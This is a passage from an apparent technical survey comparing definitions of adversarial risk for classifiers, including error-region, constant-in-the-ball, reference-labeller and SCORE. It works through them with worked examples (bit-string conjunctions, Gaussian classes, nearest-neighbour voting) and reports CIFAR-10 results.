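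The three risks are close if the assumptions hold for most inputs. The error-region and constant-in-the-ball risks can differ only because of inputs whose ball contains a point with a different true label, and the prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball risks can differ only because of inputs that h mislabels. If h mislabels 2% of inputs, and 1% of inputs have a ball containing a different true label, no two of the risks differ by more than three percentage points. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, accordingly treat the definitions as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small perturbations.

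### Where they disagree: learning conjunctions

Diochnos and colleagues chose a simple learning problem in which truth proximity fails. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely. The target and the learner's hypothesis are both conjunctions, each with its own list of selected bits. They measured robustness as the average number of bits the adversary must flip to succeed, with no limit on the radius. If the hypothesis lists k bits and the target lists t bits, and the lists differ, the results are:

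| Definition | Average number of flips |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | k/2 + 2^(−k) |
| Constant in the ball | more than k/4, less than k + 1/2 |
| Error region | at least min(k, t)/16, at most min(k, t) + 1 |

The prediction-change formula follows from counting zeros. To change the hypothesis's answer from 0 to 1, the adversary must flip every listed bit that is 0, and on average, half of the listed bits are 0. If the answer is 1, flipping any one listed bit changes it to 0.

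For the error region, the adversary only has to make the two conjunctions disagree. Setting every bit in the shorter conjunction to 1 takes at most min(k, t) flips. If the longer conjunction is still 0, the two now disagree. If it is 1, the adversary flips a bit that appears only in the longer conjunction.

Suppose the target lists 5 bits and the hypothesis lists 20. Prediction-change robustness is about 10 bits, while error-region robustness is at most 6. If the hypothesis's list includes all five target bits, the exact error-region figure is only about 2.5, because the adversary just has to set the target's bits to 1. The true label then becomes 1, and the hypothesis almost always still answers 0. The risks at each radius differ even more:

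| Bits the adversary may flip | Prediction-change risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 3.5% | 97% |
| 6 | 5.8% | 7.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 59% | 59% | 100% |

A designer who looked only at the prediction-change or constant-in-the-ball column would call this hypothesis robust to six flips. It is stable because it answers 0 almost everywhere, and the adversary exploits this by changing the true label while the prediction stays 0.

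Diochnos and colleagues also tested two learning algorithms on 100-bit strings, averaging over 500 runs for each of 30 target sizes from 1 to 100. One of them, FIND-S, starts with the conjunction of all 100 bits and drops every bit that is 0 in some training example labelled 1. It was trained on 7,232 strings per run. If the target lists 20 bits or more, examples labelled 1 are so rare (about one string in a million at 20 bits) that the training set almost never contains any, and FIND-S keeps all 100 bits. Its robustness is then about 50 bits under the prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball definitions, whatever the target, but only about half the target's size under the error-region definition, or 10 bits for a 20-bit target. For targets of up to 8 bits, FIND-S always found the target itself, so its error-region robustness was infinite.

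The Swapping Algorithm searches for a short conjunction, in this experiment at most 8 bits long, by adding, removing or exchanging one bit at a time. It finds targets within that limit exactly and approximates longer ones with an error of at most 1%. For these longer targets, the hypothesis is shorter than the target, so min(k, t) equals k. The three measures are nearly equal for targets of 20 bits or more, at about 4 bits. On a 20-bit target, FIND-S appears about twelve times as robust as the Swapping Algorithm under prediction change, but only two to three times as robust under the error-region definition.

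### How much of the data lies near a small error region

For conjunctions, the number of bits the adversary must flip depends on the lengths of the two lists. Diochnos and colleagues also proved a bound for every target and every classifier on the uniform hypercube, where all n-bit strings are equally likely. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets of a given size have the fewest neighbours. On the hypercube, these are the Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones, so any other error region of the same probability expands at least as fast.

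The number of ones in a random string is approximately normal, with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones form a Hamming ball and lie at least 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17√n bits, below the mean. If this ball is the error region, an adversary who can flip that many bits can push every string with at most n/2 ones into it. The risk of any classifier with 1% error thus rises to at least 50%. For n = 10,000, this takes about 117 flips, or 1.2% of the bits, and twice as many flips raise the risk to 99%. The share of bits needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

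This is the best case for the classifier. If its errors were scattered at random over 1% of the strings, each 10,000-bit string would have about 100 misclassified neighbours, and an adversary could reach an error from almost any string by flipping one bit.

The bound applies only to imperfect classifiers, because it works by expanding an existing error region and the target function's error region is empty. It also weakens as accuracy improves. With n = 10,000, guaranteeing a risk of 50% takes about 82 flips for a classifier with a 5% error, 117 at 1%, 155 at 0.1% and 238 at one in a million. A conflict between accuracy and robustness would instead make the limit tighter for more accurate classifiers.

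*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any concentrated space, where almost every point lies close to any set that holds half the probability. Suppose the error region E has probability 1%, and let b be a distance such that, for every set with half the probability, the points farther than b from it have a total probability of less than 1%.

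At least half of all points lie within b of E. Otherwise, the points farther than b from E would hold more than half the probability, and all of E would be that far from them. This is impossible, because less than 1% of points can lie farther than b from a set with more than half the probability. By the same property, more than 99% of points lie within b of that half, and so within 2b of E. High-dimensional spheres, normal distributions and strings of independent symbols are all concentrated in this way.

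Images seem to be different. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for sets of images with few neighbours by cutting the input space in two with a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10 they found a region that holds 5.2% of the test images, with only 6.3% lying in it or within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The best region found by an earlier search method had 18.1% by the same measure. A classifier that erred only in the new region would have an error-region risk of 6.3%, so concentration alone doesn't force classifiers with a 5% error to be fragile on such images. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that it may still be impossible to learn that classifier.

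There is good reason to doubt that anyone could. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that such calculations ignore the labels. They prove that, for two normally distributed classes with the true boundary midway between them, the error region with the fewest neighbours lies far out in a tail, among the inputs that are easiest to classify.

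In the example with classes centred on −1 and +1, suppose the true label is 0 for inputs below 0 and 1 for inputs above 0. A classifier that errs only on the top 1% of inputs, those above about 3.05, has an error-region risk of 3% at ε = 0.5. A more realistic classifier puts its threshold at 0.04 instead of 0. It also errs on 1% of inputs, but these lie where the classes meet, so its error-region risk is 25%.

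The evidence on image resolution also leaves the cause of adversarial examples open. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to several sizes and found that each class occupies an exponentially smaller share of the input space as resolution rises, which contradicts the even spread that many concentration theorems assume. Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to construct at higher resolution for every kind of network they tested.

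### If no available classifier equals the target

The proof that accuracy and robustness don't conflict under error-region risk uses the target function, so it fails if the learner must choose from a set that leaves the target out. Suppose half of all inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, another 45% between 5 and 6, and the last 5% between 10 and 11, and let ε = 0.5. The learner has two classifiers to choose from:

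| Classifier | Where it errs | Standard risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | from 0.49 to 0.51 | 1% | 50% |
| B | from 10 to 11 | 5% | 5% |

A is wrong on only 1% of inputs, but its errors lie in the middle of the interval from 0 to 1, which holds half of the data, and the adversary can move any input in that interval into them. B is wrong on 5% of inputs, but no other input lies near its errors. A has the lower standard risk and B the lower error-region risk, so choosing between them involves a strict trade-off. The calculation depends only on where each classifier disagrees with the target, not on the true labels themselves. If the adversary attacks a share λ of inputs, A's overall error is 1% + 49% × λ and B's is 5%, so B is the better choice once λ exceeds about 8%.

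Adding the target function to the set removes the trade-off, but adding a classifier that is almost the target may not. In the example with the normal classes, a threshold at 0.001 misclassifies only about 0.02% of inputs, but its error-region risk at ε = 0.5 is 24% because 24% of the data lies within 0.5 of a misclassified point. Moving the threshold closer to 0 can make the standard risk arbitrarily small, but the error-region risk stays at about 24% unless the threshold is exactly 0, when the risk is 0. The classifier that errs only in the tail mislabels about 40 times as many unaltered inputs as the threshold at 0.001, but has about an eighth of its error-region risk.

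The theorem that the trade-off vanishes is therefore weaker in practice than it sounds. Networks of a fixed size can represent only some functions, and a finite training set rarely determines a boundary exactly. Among the classifiers a designer can obtain, the most accurate may not be the most robust under this definition either.

### Inputs that have no true label

Error-region risk requires a true label at every point the adversary can reach, including points that the data distribution never produces. The data may not determine those labels. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with strings whose first two bits are always equal. One possible target function returns the first bit, and another returns the second. They agree on every string that can occur, so a learner can't distinguish them with any amount of data, but they disagree if the adversary flips only one of those bits.

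If the first candidate is the target, the second has a standard risk of 0 and an error-region risk of 1 at ε = 1. The two candidates give different answers on an altered string, so any classifier the learner chooses disagrees with one of them there. Its error-region risks under the two targets therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

Muthukumar and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by excluding points outside the input domain, arguing that a classifier need not label them. If the domain contains only the strings that can occur, the second candidate's risk falls from 1 to 0, because the adversary can no longer make the first two bits differ. The result therefore depends on whether a string that never occurs has a true label. Assigning labels to such strings would require a rule, and the obvious one, copying the label of the nearest string that can occur,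 gives a tie here.

People can label images that aren't in the dataset, but they don't always agree. Zhang and Evans used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that many people had labelled, and gave each image an uncertainty score. The score is 1 minus the share of people who chose the assigned label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. It is 0 if everyone chose the assigned label and 1 if another label is just as popular. If an image's assigned label is "cat", and 70% of people call it a cat and 30% a dog, its score is 0.6. The images that leading classifiers mislabel had much higher scores than images picked at random.

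Classifiers therefore tend to err where the true label is most doubtful. Error-region risk magnifies the effect of that doubt, because each disputed image can make all its neighbours count as vulnerable. In the example with classifiers A and B, if people could defend either label between 0.49 and 0.51, A's risk would be 50% or 0% depending on which label the researcher chose.

Error-region risk is also hard to measure because altered inputs lack labels, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the constant-in-the-ball definition instead. Prescott and colleagues note that if labels are partly random even on the data, the error-region definition does not apply as it stands, because there is no target function to compare with. A Bayes classifier can replace the target function, but a distribution may have several Bayes classifiers, and the risk can depend on which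 one is used.

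## Risk relative to a reference labeller

Reference-labeller risk leaves out every perturbation that changes the label, so it needs a labeller to decide which ones those are. Suggala and colleagues call this labeller the base classifier, written g here, and suggest human vision for image tasks. Error-region risk also needs a labeller, but it includes perturbations that change the label and requires the classifier to predict the new label.

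### Which perturbations count

A perturbation from x to some x′ in the ball around x is adversarial for a classifier h, relative to g, if it meets these conditions:

- h(x) = g(x), so h agrees with the reference at the start.
- g(x′) = g(x), so the reference keeps its label.
- h(x′) ≠ g(x), so h ends up disagreeing with the reference.

The risk is the probability that the adversary can find such a perturbation:

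A_g(h) = Pr[h(x) = g(x), and h(x′) ≠ g(x) for some x′ in B(x, ε) with g(x′) = g(x)].

For the two balanced normal classes centred on −1 and +1, let ε = 0.5 and let the Bayes classifier be both h and g. The adversary can push 24% of the inputs across the boundary at 0, but the reference label changes there too, so none of these perturbations counts and A_g(h) = 0.

Mu and Lim point out that the usual definition of an adversarial example is ambiguous. If a classifier h assigns different labels to x and x′, one could just as well start from x′ and call x the adversarial example. A reference labeller that gives both points the same label removes the ambiguity, because h is wrong wherever it disagrees with that label.

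The condition h(x) = g(x) excludes from A_g the points where h and g disagree before any perturbation, leaving them to the standard risk. It also means that a constant classifier has A_g = 0 for every reference, since its prediction never changes. Suggala and colleagues therefore minimise the combined objective R(h) + λA_g(h), where λ ≥ 0. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) combines both terms in one loss, which is 1 if h is wrong at x or at any perturbed point with the same true label as x. If each input has only one possible label and g assigns it, the average of this loss equals the combined objective at λ = 1.

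### A Bayes classifier as reference

Suggala and colleagues proved that if g is a Bayes classifier, every minimiser of the combined objective is also a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of λ. The proof takes three steps:

1. The reference has the lowest possible standard risk, R(g) = R*.
2. It also has A_g(g) = 0, because no perturbation can both preserve and change g's label. Its objective is therefore R*, for every λ.
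3. Any classifier that is not a Bayes classifier has a standard risk above R*, and its A_g is at least 0. Its objective is therefore larger than that of g.

So g minimises both the standard risk and the reference-labeller risk, and there is no trade-off. This result needs no margin condition, unlike the corresponding one for constant-in-the-ball risk. It also holds for the logistic loss if the probability of label 1 is at least some fixed distance from ½ at almost every input. The two normal classes do not meet this condition, because the two labels are almost equally likely near 0.

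Suggala and colleagues infer that ordinary training on unlimited data is enough to produce a robust classifier if the Bayes classifier is unique apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. This needs a qualification, because the adversary can move inputs into a set of probability zero. For the two normal classes, a classifier that matches the Bayes classifier everywhere except at the single input 1 is just as accurate, but its reference-labeller risk is 22%.

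If g is not a Bayes classifier, there can again be a trade-off. Suppose the reference for the two normal classes is a biased labeller with its threshold at 0.3 instead of 0. The reference has a standard risk of 16.9% and, as always, a risk of 0 relative to itself. The Bayes classifier has a standard risk of 15.9%, but its reference-labeller risk is 12%, because the adversary can move any input between −0.5 and 0 into the strip from 0 to 0.3, where the Bayes classifier outputs 1 and the reference outputs 0. No classifier minimises both risks, and the biased labeller has a lower combined objective than the Bayes classifier once λ exceeds about 0.09.

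The no-trade-off theorem is true by construction. Every classifier is perfectly robust relative to itself, including one that labels every image a 3, so the proof uses nothing about the data beyond the accuracy of g. The theorem is therefore no evidence that anyone can train an accurate and robust network. But it does change the question of a trade-off to whether the labels in the data and the judgement of which perturbations are harmless come from the same source. The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues built to prove a trade-off is a good test case.

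### The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues

The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone predicts the label 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by −2ηy, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class. The adversary can't change the sign of x₁, which is 1 or −1.

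Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has standard risk r, its accuracy under this attack is at most

r · p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof rests on the inputs where the strong feature and the mean of the weak features have opposite signs, called mixed inputs here. Without an attack, 5% of inputs are mixed, and the weak features give the correct label. The attack reverses the weak features, so 95% of inputs are now mixed, and x₁ gives the correct label. A classifier cannot tell the two situations apart, because mixed inputs have the same distribution in both. Let u be the share of mixed inputs on which it answers with the sign of x₁. Let v be the share of the other inputs on which it answers against both kinds of feature. Then

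standard risk = (1 − p)u + pv, and accuracy under attack = pu + (1 − p)v.

Since p is at least ½, a classifier's accuracy under the attack is at most p/(1 − p) times r, its error rate without the attack. The bound is tight at r = 1 − p, where the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches accuracy p with or without the attack.

Let z be the sum of the weak features divided by √d, so that z is normal with mean 3y and variance 1. The Bayes classifier combines both kinds of feature, predicting +1 when z + 0.49x₁ is positive, and its standard risk is about 0.05%. (A perturbed x₁ may no longer be exactly 1 or −1, so let the classifier use the sign of x₁.) The attack moves z by 6, from around 3y to around −3y, and changes the Bayes classifier's prediction on 99.4% of inputs. The perturbation that makes an accurate classifier wrong here therefore nearly always changes the most probable label too.

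The risks of three classifiers at ε = 0.06 are as follows:

| Classifier | Standard risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Risk relative to the Bayes classifier | Risk relative to the sign of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.05% | 99.4% | 0 | 94% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.13% | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of x₁ | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy and robustness do not conflict when the Bayes classifier is the reference. With the same data and adversary, they do conflict if the reference uses only the strong feature. Shifting the weak features never changes that reference's label, so all the attacks count. Removing the Bayes classifier's 94% risk then means giving up the weak features, which lowers accuracy by about five points.

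Suggala and colleagues defend the Bayes reference by arguing that people usually supply the labels, which makes a person the Bayes classifier for the task. In this distribution, a person who looked only at x₁ could not have supplied the labels, since x₁ matches them only 95% of the time. A radiologist might also not be the Bayes classifier if the labels come from biopsies and a network picks up faint patterns in the scans that no radiologist notices. The radiologist would regard changes to those patterns as harmless, although they change the most probable diagnosis. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than machine learning models on some benchmarks, and suggest that the models may gain their advantage from brittle features that people ignore. If so, a human reference is not a Bayes classifier on those benchmarks, and the theorem does not apply.

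### Why ordinary training is not enough

Even with a Bayes reference, a classifier can be nearly optimal on unaltered data and have a reference-labeller risk of 95%, as the middle row of the table shows. The average of the weak features is almost as accurate as the Bayes classifier, and the two disagree on only about 0.1% of unaltered inputs. When x₁ is +1, they disagree where z lies between −0.49 and 0. The adversary can move nearly every input of class +1 into that range, where the Bayes classifier still predicts +1 but the average predicts −1.

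Suggala and colleagues proved three theorems about this gap, all for two balanced normal classes with means w and −w, an ℓ∞ adversary and the Bayes classifier as the reference. The Bayes classifier predicts the sign of the sum of the features weighted by w.

In the first theorem, all d features are equally informative, with a mean of ±√(2/d), but the learner can use only the first d/2. The best classifier that uses those features has a standard risk of 16%, against 8% for the Bayes classifier, so the excess is below 0.1. The adversary lowers every feature that the learner's classifier uses and raises the others by the same amount. This flips the learner's prediction but does not change the reference's sum of all the features. With 10,000 features, shifting each one by about 0.06 is enough, compared with a natural standard deviation of 1.

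The theorem puts the adversarial risk above 95% in this case, but that figure must include inputs on which the learner's classifier and the reference disagree before any perturbation. These make up about 13% of inputs, and Suggala and colleagues' definition counts them as ordinary errors. The adversarial risk under that definition can therefore be at most about 87%, which is still close to total failure.

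The second theorem removes the restriction on the learner and considers a classifier that is slightly wrong. Only k of the d features carry information. The learner's classifier weights these correctly but also puts a small weight of 1/√(d − k), positive or negative, on each irrelevant feature. In the case worked out in the proof, its standard risk is 2.3%, against 1.4% for the Bayes classifier, so the excess is within the theorem's limit of 0.02. With 10,000 irrelevant features, the adversary shifts each of them by about 0.1. These shifts add up in the learner's sum but don't change the reference labeller's, so the adversarial risk is at least 0.95.

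In the third theorem, the irrelevant features are now always 0 in the data, as the corner pixels of a digit image might be. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so the weights on these features keep their random starting values. They have no effect on unaltered data, and the learner's excess standard risk over the Bayes classifier goes to 0. (The theorem gives the standard risk itself as 0, which can't be right because the classes overlap.) But the adversary can move these features away from 0, and the adversarial risk is again at least 0.95.

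More data or longer training would not help in this last case, because many Bayes classifiers fit the data equally well and standard risk cannot distinguish them. Suggala and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is needed to choose a robust one. But this result depends on which Bayes classifier is the reference. Theirs has zero weight on the constant features. If the reference were instead the classifier that gradient descent found, that classifier would have a risk of 0, by the same theorem that removes the trade-off. The data can't be used to choose between these references, because the constant features are zero in every input. The choice needs a reason from outside the data, which is easy to find here because people readily judge that a speck in the corner of an image should not change the digit.

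### When the labels are random

So far the reference labeller has given each point one label. But for an input like the hurried pen stroke, which may be a 1 or a 7, "the true label of x′" could mean several things.

If a label were drawn at random for every point in the ball, every classifier would fail, because the ball contains so many points that some would almost certainly get a label that differs from the classifier's answer. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) describes being correct at every nearby point as harder than making a correct prediction that stays the same nearby, especially when labels are uncertain.

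Suggala and colleagues use the most probable label as the reference, which makes the question answerable but treats a 51% majority like a 99% one. They assume that ties have probability zero.

A definition can judge the prediction by the most probable label at x, the Bayes label, or by the label actually drawn there, which the adversary may know. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) treats the analogous choice for numerical outcomes, each of which is the value of a true function plus random noise. Measuring the worst-case error against the observed outcome instead of the true function adds at most the average size of the noise. The same argument works for two classes. If some x′ in the ball makes h differ from the drawn label, then either some x′ makes it differ from the Bayes label at x, or the drawn label was not the Bayes label. The two risks therefore differ by at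 most the Bayes risk R*, which is 15.9% for the two normal classes. The Bayes risk is large for noisy data and negligible for clearly written digits.

### Self-consistent robust error

A classifier can also output a probability for each label, and the comparison can then be between whole distributions. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, write p(x) for the true label probabilities at x and q(x) for the model's. They measure the difference with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The usual training objective is, in expectation,

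the average over x of the largest KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′)) for x′ in B(x, ε).

This asks the model to give the probabilities at x everywhere in the ball. Pang and colleagues change one symbol and call the result self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

the average over x of the largest KL(p(x′) ‖ q(x′)) for x′ in B(x, ε).

A model with q = p has a SCORE of 0, the lowest possible value, so the most accurate model is also the most robust. Under the usual objective, p may not be the best model even when the data follow p. In the example with two normal classes, label 1 has a probability of 73% at the input 0.5, and the adversary can move the input to 0, where the probability is 50%. A model with q = p then has a loss of 0.11 at the input 0.5, the same as a model that predicts 50% everywhere.

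In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 samples, a small network trained on the usual objective did not converge to the true probabilities, and one trained on SCORE nearly did. Pang and colleagues could compute SCORE in this test because they had chosen the probabilities themselves. Nobody knows p(x′) for photographs, and the researchers' estimates of how it changes between nearby images were too noisy to use.

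They turned to a bound instead. Replace the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, and let C be the average over x of the largest D between p(x) and p(x′) in the ball. Then

|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C.

The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality, since the path from p(x′) to q(x′) can go through p(x). The constant C depends only on the data and measures how much the true probabilities vary within a ball. Reducing the usual error lowers the upper bound on SCORE, but once the usual error falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower bound, because the model has become smoother than the true probabilities. In the one-dimensional test, SCORE fell for about the first 100 training steps and began to rise when the usual error reached C. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of why the robustness of adversarially trained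 networks on new data often declines late in training.

So for real images they kept the usual objective but measured the difference with the squared error instead of the KL divergence. Plain distances, to which the bound applies directly, worked poorly. The table gives the 2022 results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. All the networks used TRADES or a method based on it, and the two WideResNets also trained on a million generated images.

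| Network | Measure | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | KL divergence | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-18 | squared error | 83.8% | 49.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | KL divergence | 86.0% | 60.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | squared error | 88.6% | 61.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | KL divergence | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | squared error | 89.0% | 63.4% |

Standard accuracy rose by two to three points with little or no loss of robustness. Some of the gain on the WideResNets may come from the weight TRADES puts on robustness. With squared error at both settings, lowering that weight from 6 to 3 raised the smaller WideResNet's standard accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6%. The experiments don't test SCORE directly, because no network was trained on it.

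Pang and colleagues measured robustness in the usual way, by comparing the prediction at x′ with the original label. They justified this by assuming that the most probable label never changes within a ball, although its probability may. This assumption is the margin condition, under which constant-in-the-ball risk already has no trade-off with accuracy, so the new definition doesn't change error rates in the case they consider. If the assumption fails, the error-rate version of SCORE is the error-region risk with a Bayes classifier as the target. SCORE's contribution is to explain how the usual training objective can make a model less accurate than it needs to be, because it requires stable probabilities even where the labels are stable.

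*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) gave a related explanation a few months earlier. Adversarial training gives a perturbed image the label of the original, although the perturbed image has different label probabilities, so the model in effect learns from partly wrong labels. Correcting the labels with adjusted model predictions reduced the decline in robustness late in training.

Pang and colleagues acknowledged that a trade-off remained in practice and attributed it to limited training data. The trade-off has persisted since. To improve it, *Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes a new adversarial risk that is defined separately for misclassified inputs, inputs near the decision boundary and all other inputs. Bunzel found that the standard accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models at the same radius ranged from 82% to 94% in 2026.

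### Doing without an observable reference

The definition of Suggala and colleagues is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires knowing g(x′) for every x′ that an attack might try, and people cannot label millions of perturbed images during training. They suggest using a large network trained on related data as a substitute for the reference.

This substitute could hide the problem it is meant to measure. Tsipras and colleagues observe that in their distribution, classifiers trained normally on separate samples all rely on the weak features, so an attack on one works on the others. If one of them were the reference, the attack would flip its label too, and the perturbation would no longer count as adversarial. The trained classifier would appear robust although the strong feature had not changed. A substitute therefore has to be robust already, in the way people are.

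Accuracy on perturbed inputs can be bounded without labelling each one if there is a limit on how often perturbations change the true label. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) considers perturbations drawn at random. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate, and random perturbations change its prediction 2% of the time and the true label 1% of the time. The classifier can be wrong after a perturbation only if it was already wrong, its prediction changed or the true label changed. Its error rate is therefore at most 5% + 2% + 1% = 8%, so it is at least 92% accurate on the perturbed inputs. An adversary chooses the worst perturbation, so the limit would have to cover every point in the ball.

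Muthukumar and colleagues replace the reference with a measure built from training images. They call a perturbation safe if it preserves the true label and unsafe if it changes it, so only safe perturbations can be adversarial. A direction u is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. They define the threat of a perturbation as the largest value, over all unsafe directions, of

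(the distance the perturbation moves along u) / (the distance from x to the first label change along u).

On a line where the true label changes at 0, the only unsafe direction for an input at 0.4 is left. Moving it left by 0.2 has a threat of 0.5, and moving it right by any amount has a threat of 0. In any number of dimensions, moving an input to a point with a different label has a threat of at least 1, because the move covers at least the distance to the first label change. The true labelling is therefore stable under every perturbation with a threat below 1, so requiring stability below that limit does not conflict with accuracy. The limit can also exclude safe perturbations that move partly toward another class.

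The exact threat still requires the true labelling. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Muthukumar and colleagues approximate the threat by treating the directions from an image to 50 representative images from each of the other classes as unsafe. The label must change somewhere between an image and one from another class, so they assume it may change halfway.

They tested the approximation on 150 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog at five strengths, applied to 5,000 images. They counted all of these as safe and the difference between two images of different classes as unsafe. Under the ℓ∞ norm, many corruptions were as large as the differences between classes, so no radius could admit most corruptions and exclude the class changes. The new measure could do both about as well as DreamSim, a neural network that is trained on human judgements of similarity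 and needs far more preparation. However, replacing one photograph with another is a crude way to change a label, so the test does not show whether the measure would catch a subtle change, such as the 20 pixels that turn a 3 into a 5.

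## Robustness radii that adapt to the data

The threat measure of Muthukumar and colleagues compares a perturbation with the distance to the next label change, so it allows larger perturbations where the classes are further apart. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, and Chowdhury and Urner independently applied a similar idea to the perturbation ball, so that the region where a classifier's prediction must stay the same varies from input to input.

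### Too large in one place, too small in another

Chowdhury and Urner illustrate the problem with four equally likely inputs in a plane. The two on the left, (−1, 0.9) with label 0 and (−1, 1.1) with label 1, are 0.2 apart. The two on the right, (1, 0.9) with label 0 and (1, 2) with label 1, are 1.1 apart. The balls in this example do not include their edge.

A radius of 0.5 is too large for the left pair. Each input lies in the other's ball, so an accurate classifier fails on both under attack. The lowest constant-in-the-ball risk is 1/4, which a classifier can reach only by mislabelling one of the two.

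A radius of 0.1 removes that conflict but requires very little robustness on the right. A classifier that predicts 1 above height 1 and 0 below it has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0 at this radius. Its boundary is only 0.1 from the input (1, 0.9), although it could be 0.55 away. Every radius between 0.1 and 0.55 is too large for the left pair and smaller than the right pair allows.

### Extending the Bayes classifier into empty space

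Accuracy depends only on a classifier's labels where inputs occur. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, which assigns the more probable label there and, everywhere else, the label of the nearest point where inputs occur. In the four-point example, it gives each point of the plane the label of the nearest input, so its boundary is at height 1 on the left and 1.45 on the right. Chowdhury and Urner define the same classifier under the name "margin-canonical Bayes".

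Each input x also gets its own robustness region V_x. If label 1 is more probable at x, then

V_x = all points x′ that are closer to x than to any input where label 1 is not more probable.

The definition for label 0 is the same with the labels swapped, and the region of an input where the labels tie contains only that input. These regions need not be balls. The region of (1, 2) extends 0.55 downwards but has no limit upwards, because a point moving straight up from (1, 2) stays closer to it than to either input with label 0.

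Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that this classifier is right throughout V_x with probability equal to the Bayes classifier's accuracy. This is because every point in V_x is closer to x than to any input of the other class, so the classifier gives it the same label as x. An adversary confined to V_x therefore causes no additional errors, whatever the distribution.

Their other theorem is that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input. It is false as stated because it allows regions of any shape. In the four-point example, one can enlarge each region to include everything the classifier labels the same way. Each of the four regions then gains the other input of its class, and the classifier is still right throughout them.

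The claim holds for balls in this example. The two closest inputs with opposite labels are 0.2 apart, and the classifier gives each a ball of radius 0.1. If another classifier gave both a larger ball, the balls would overlap, and the shared points would need both labels. A classifier can still be more robust at one input by being less robust at another. Lowering the right-hand boundary from 1.45 to 1.2 enlarges the ball around (1, 2) from 0.55 to 0.8 and shrinks the one around (1, 0.9) to 0.3. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore call their classifier a local maximum of robustness among the most accurate classifiers.

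### How many neighbours a learner needs

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a point by majority vote among the k closest training inputs. Its accuracy approaches that of the Bayes classifier if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to 0, where n is the number of training inputs. Robustness on the adaptive regions requires further conditions.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri state the requirement for slightly smaller regions. For a factor κ below 1, a point x′ stays in the region of x only if its distance to x is less than κ times its distance to the nearest input outside the class of x. A learning method is neighbourhood consistent if, for every such κ, the probability that its classifier is right throughout the shrunken region approaches the Bayes accuracy. Nearest-neighbour voting achieves this if k grows faster than log n and k/n goes to 0.

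Their counterexample for smaller k has inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input x has label 1 with probability x. Suppose there are a million training inputs and k = 15, which is close to log n. At the input 0.75, each neighbour has about a 25% chance of having the wrong label, and the chance that at least 8 of the 15 do is 1.7%. That hardly affects accuracy, but the stretch from 0.7 to 0.8 contains about 6,700 separate groups of 15 neighbours, and more than a hundred of them will have a wrong majority. An adversary who can move the input within that stretch only has to find one. With k = 200, the chance of a wrong majority at 0.75 is below one in a trillion.

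A nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed k does even worse. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that, where labels are random, its robustness falls to 0 as the amount of data grows. It can still be fairly accurate. For example, if the Bayes classifier errs 20% of the time, a single nearest neighbour is right 68% of the time in the limit.

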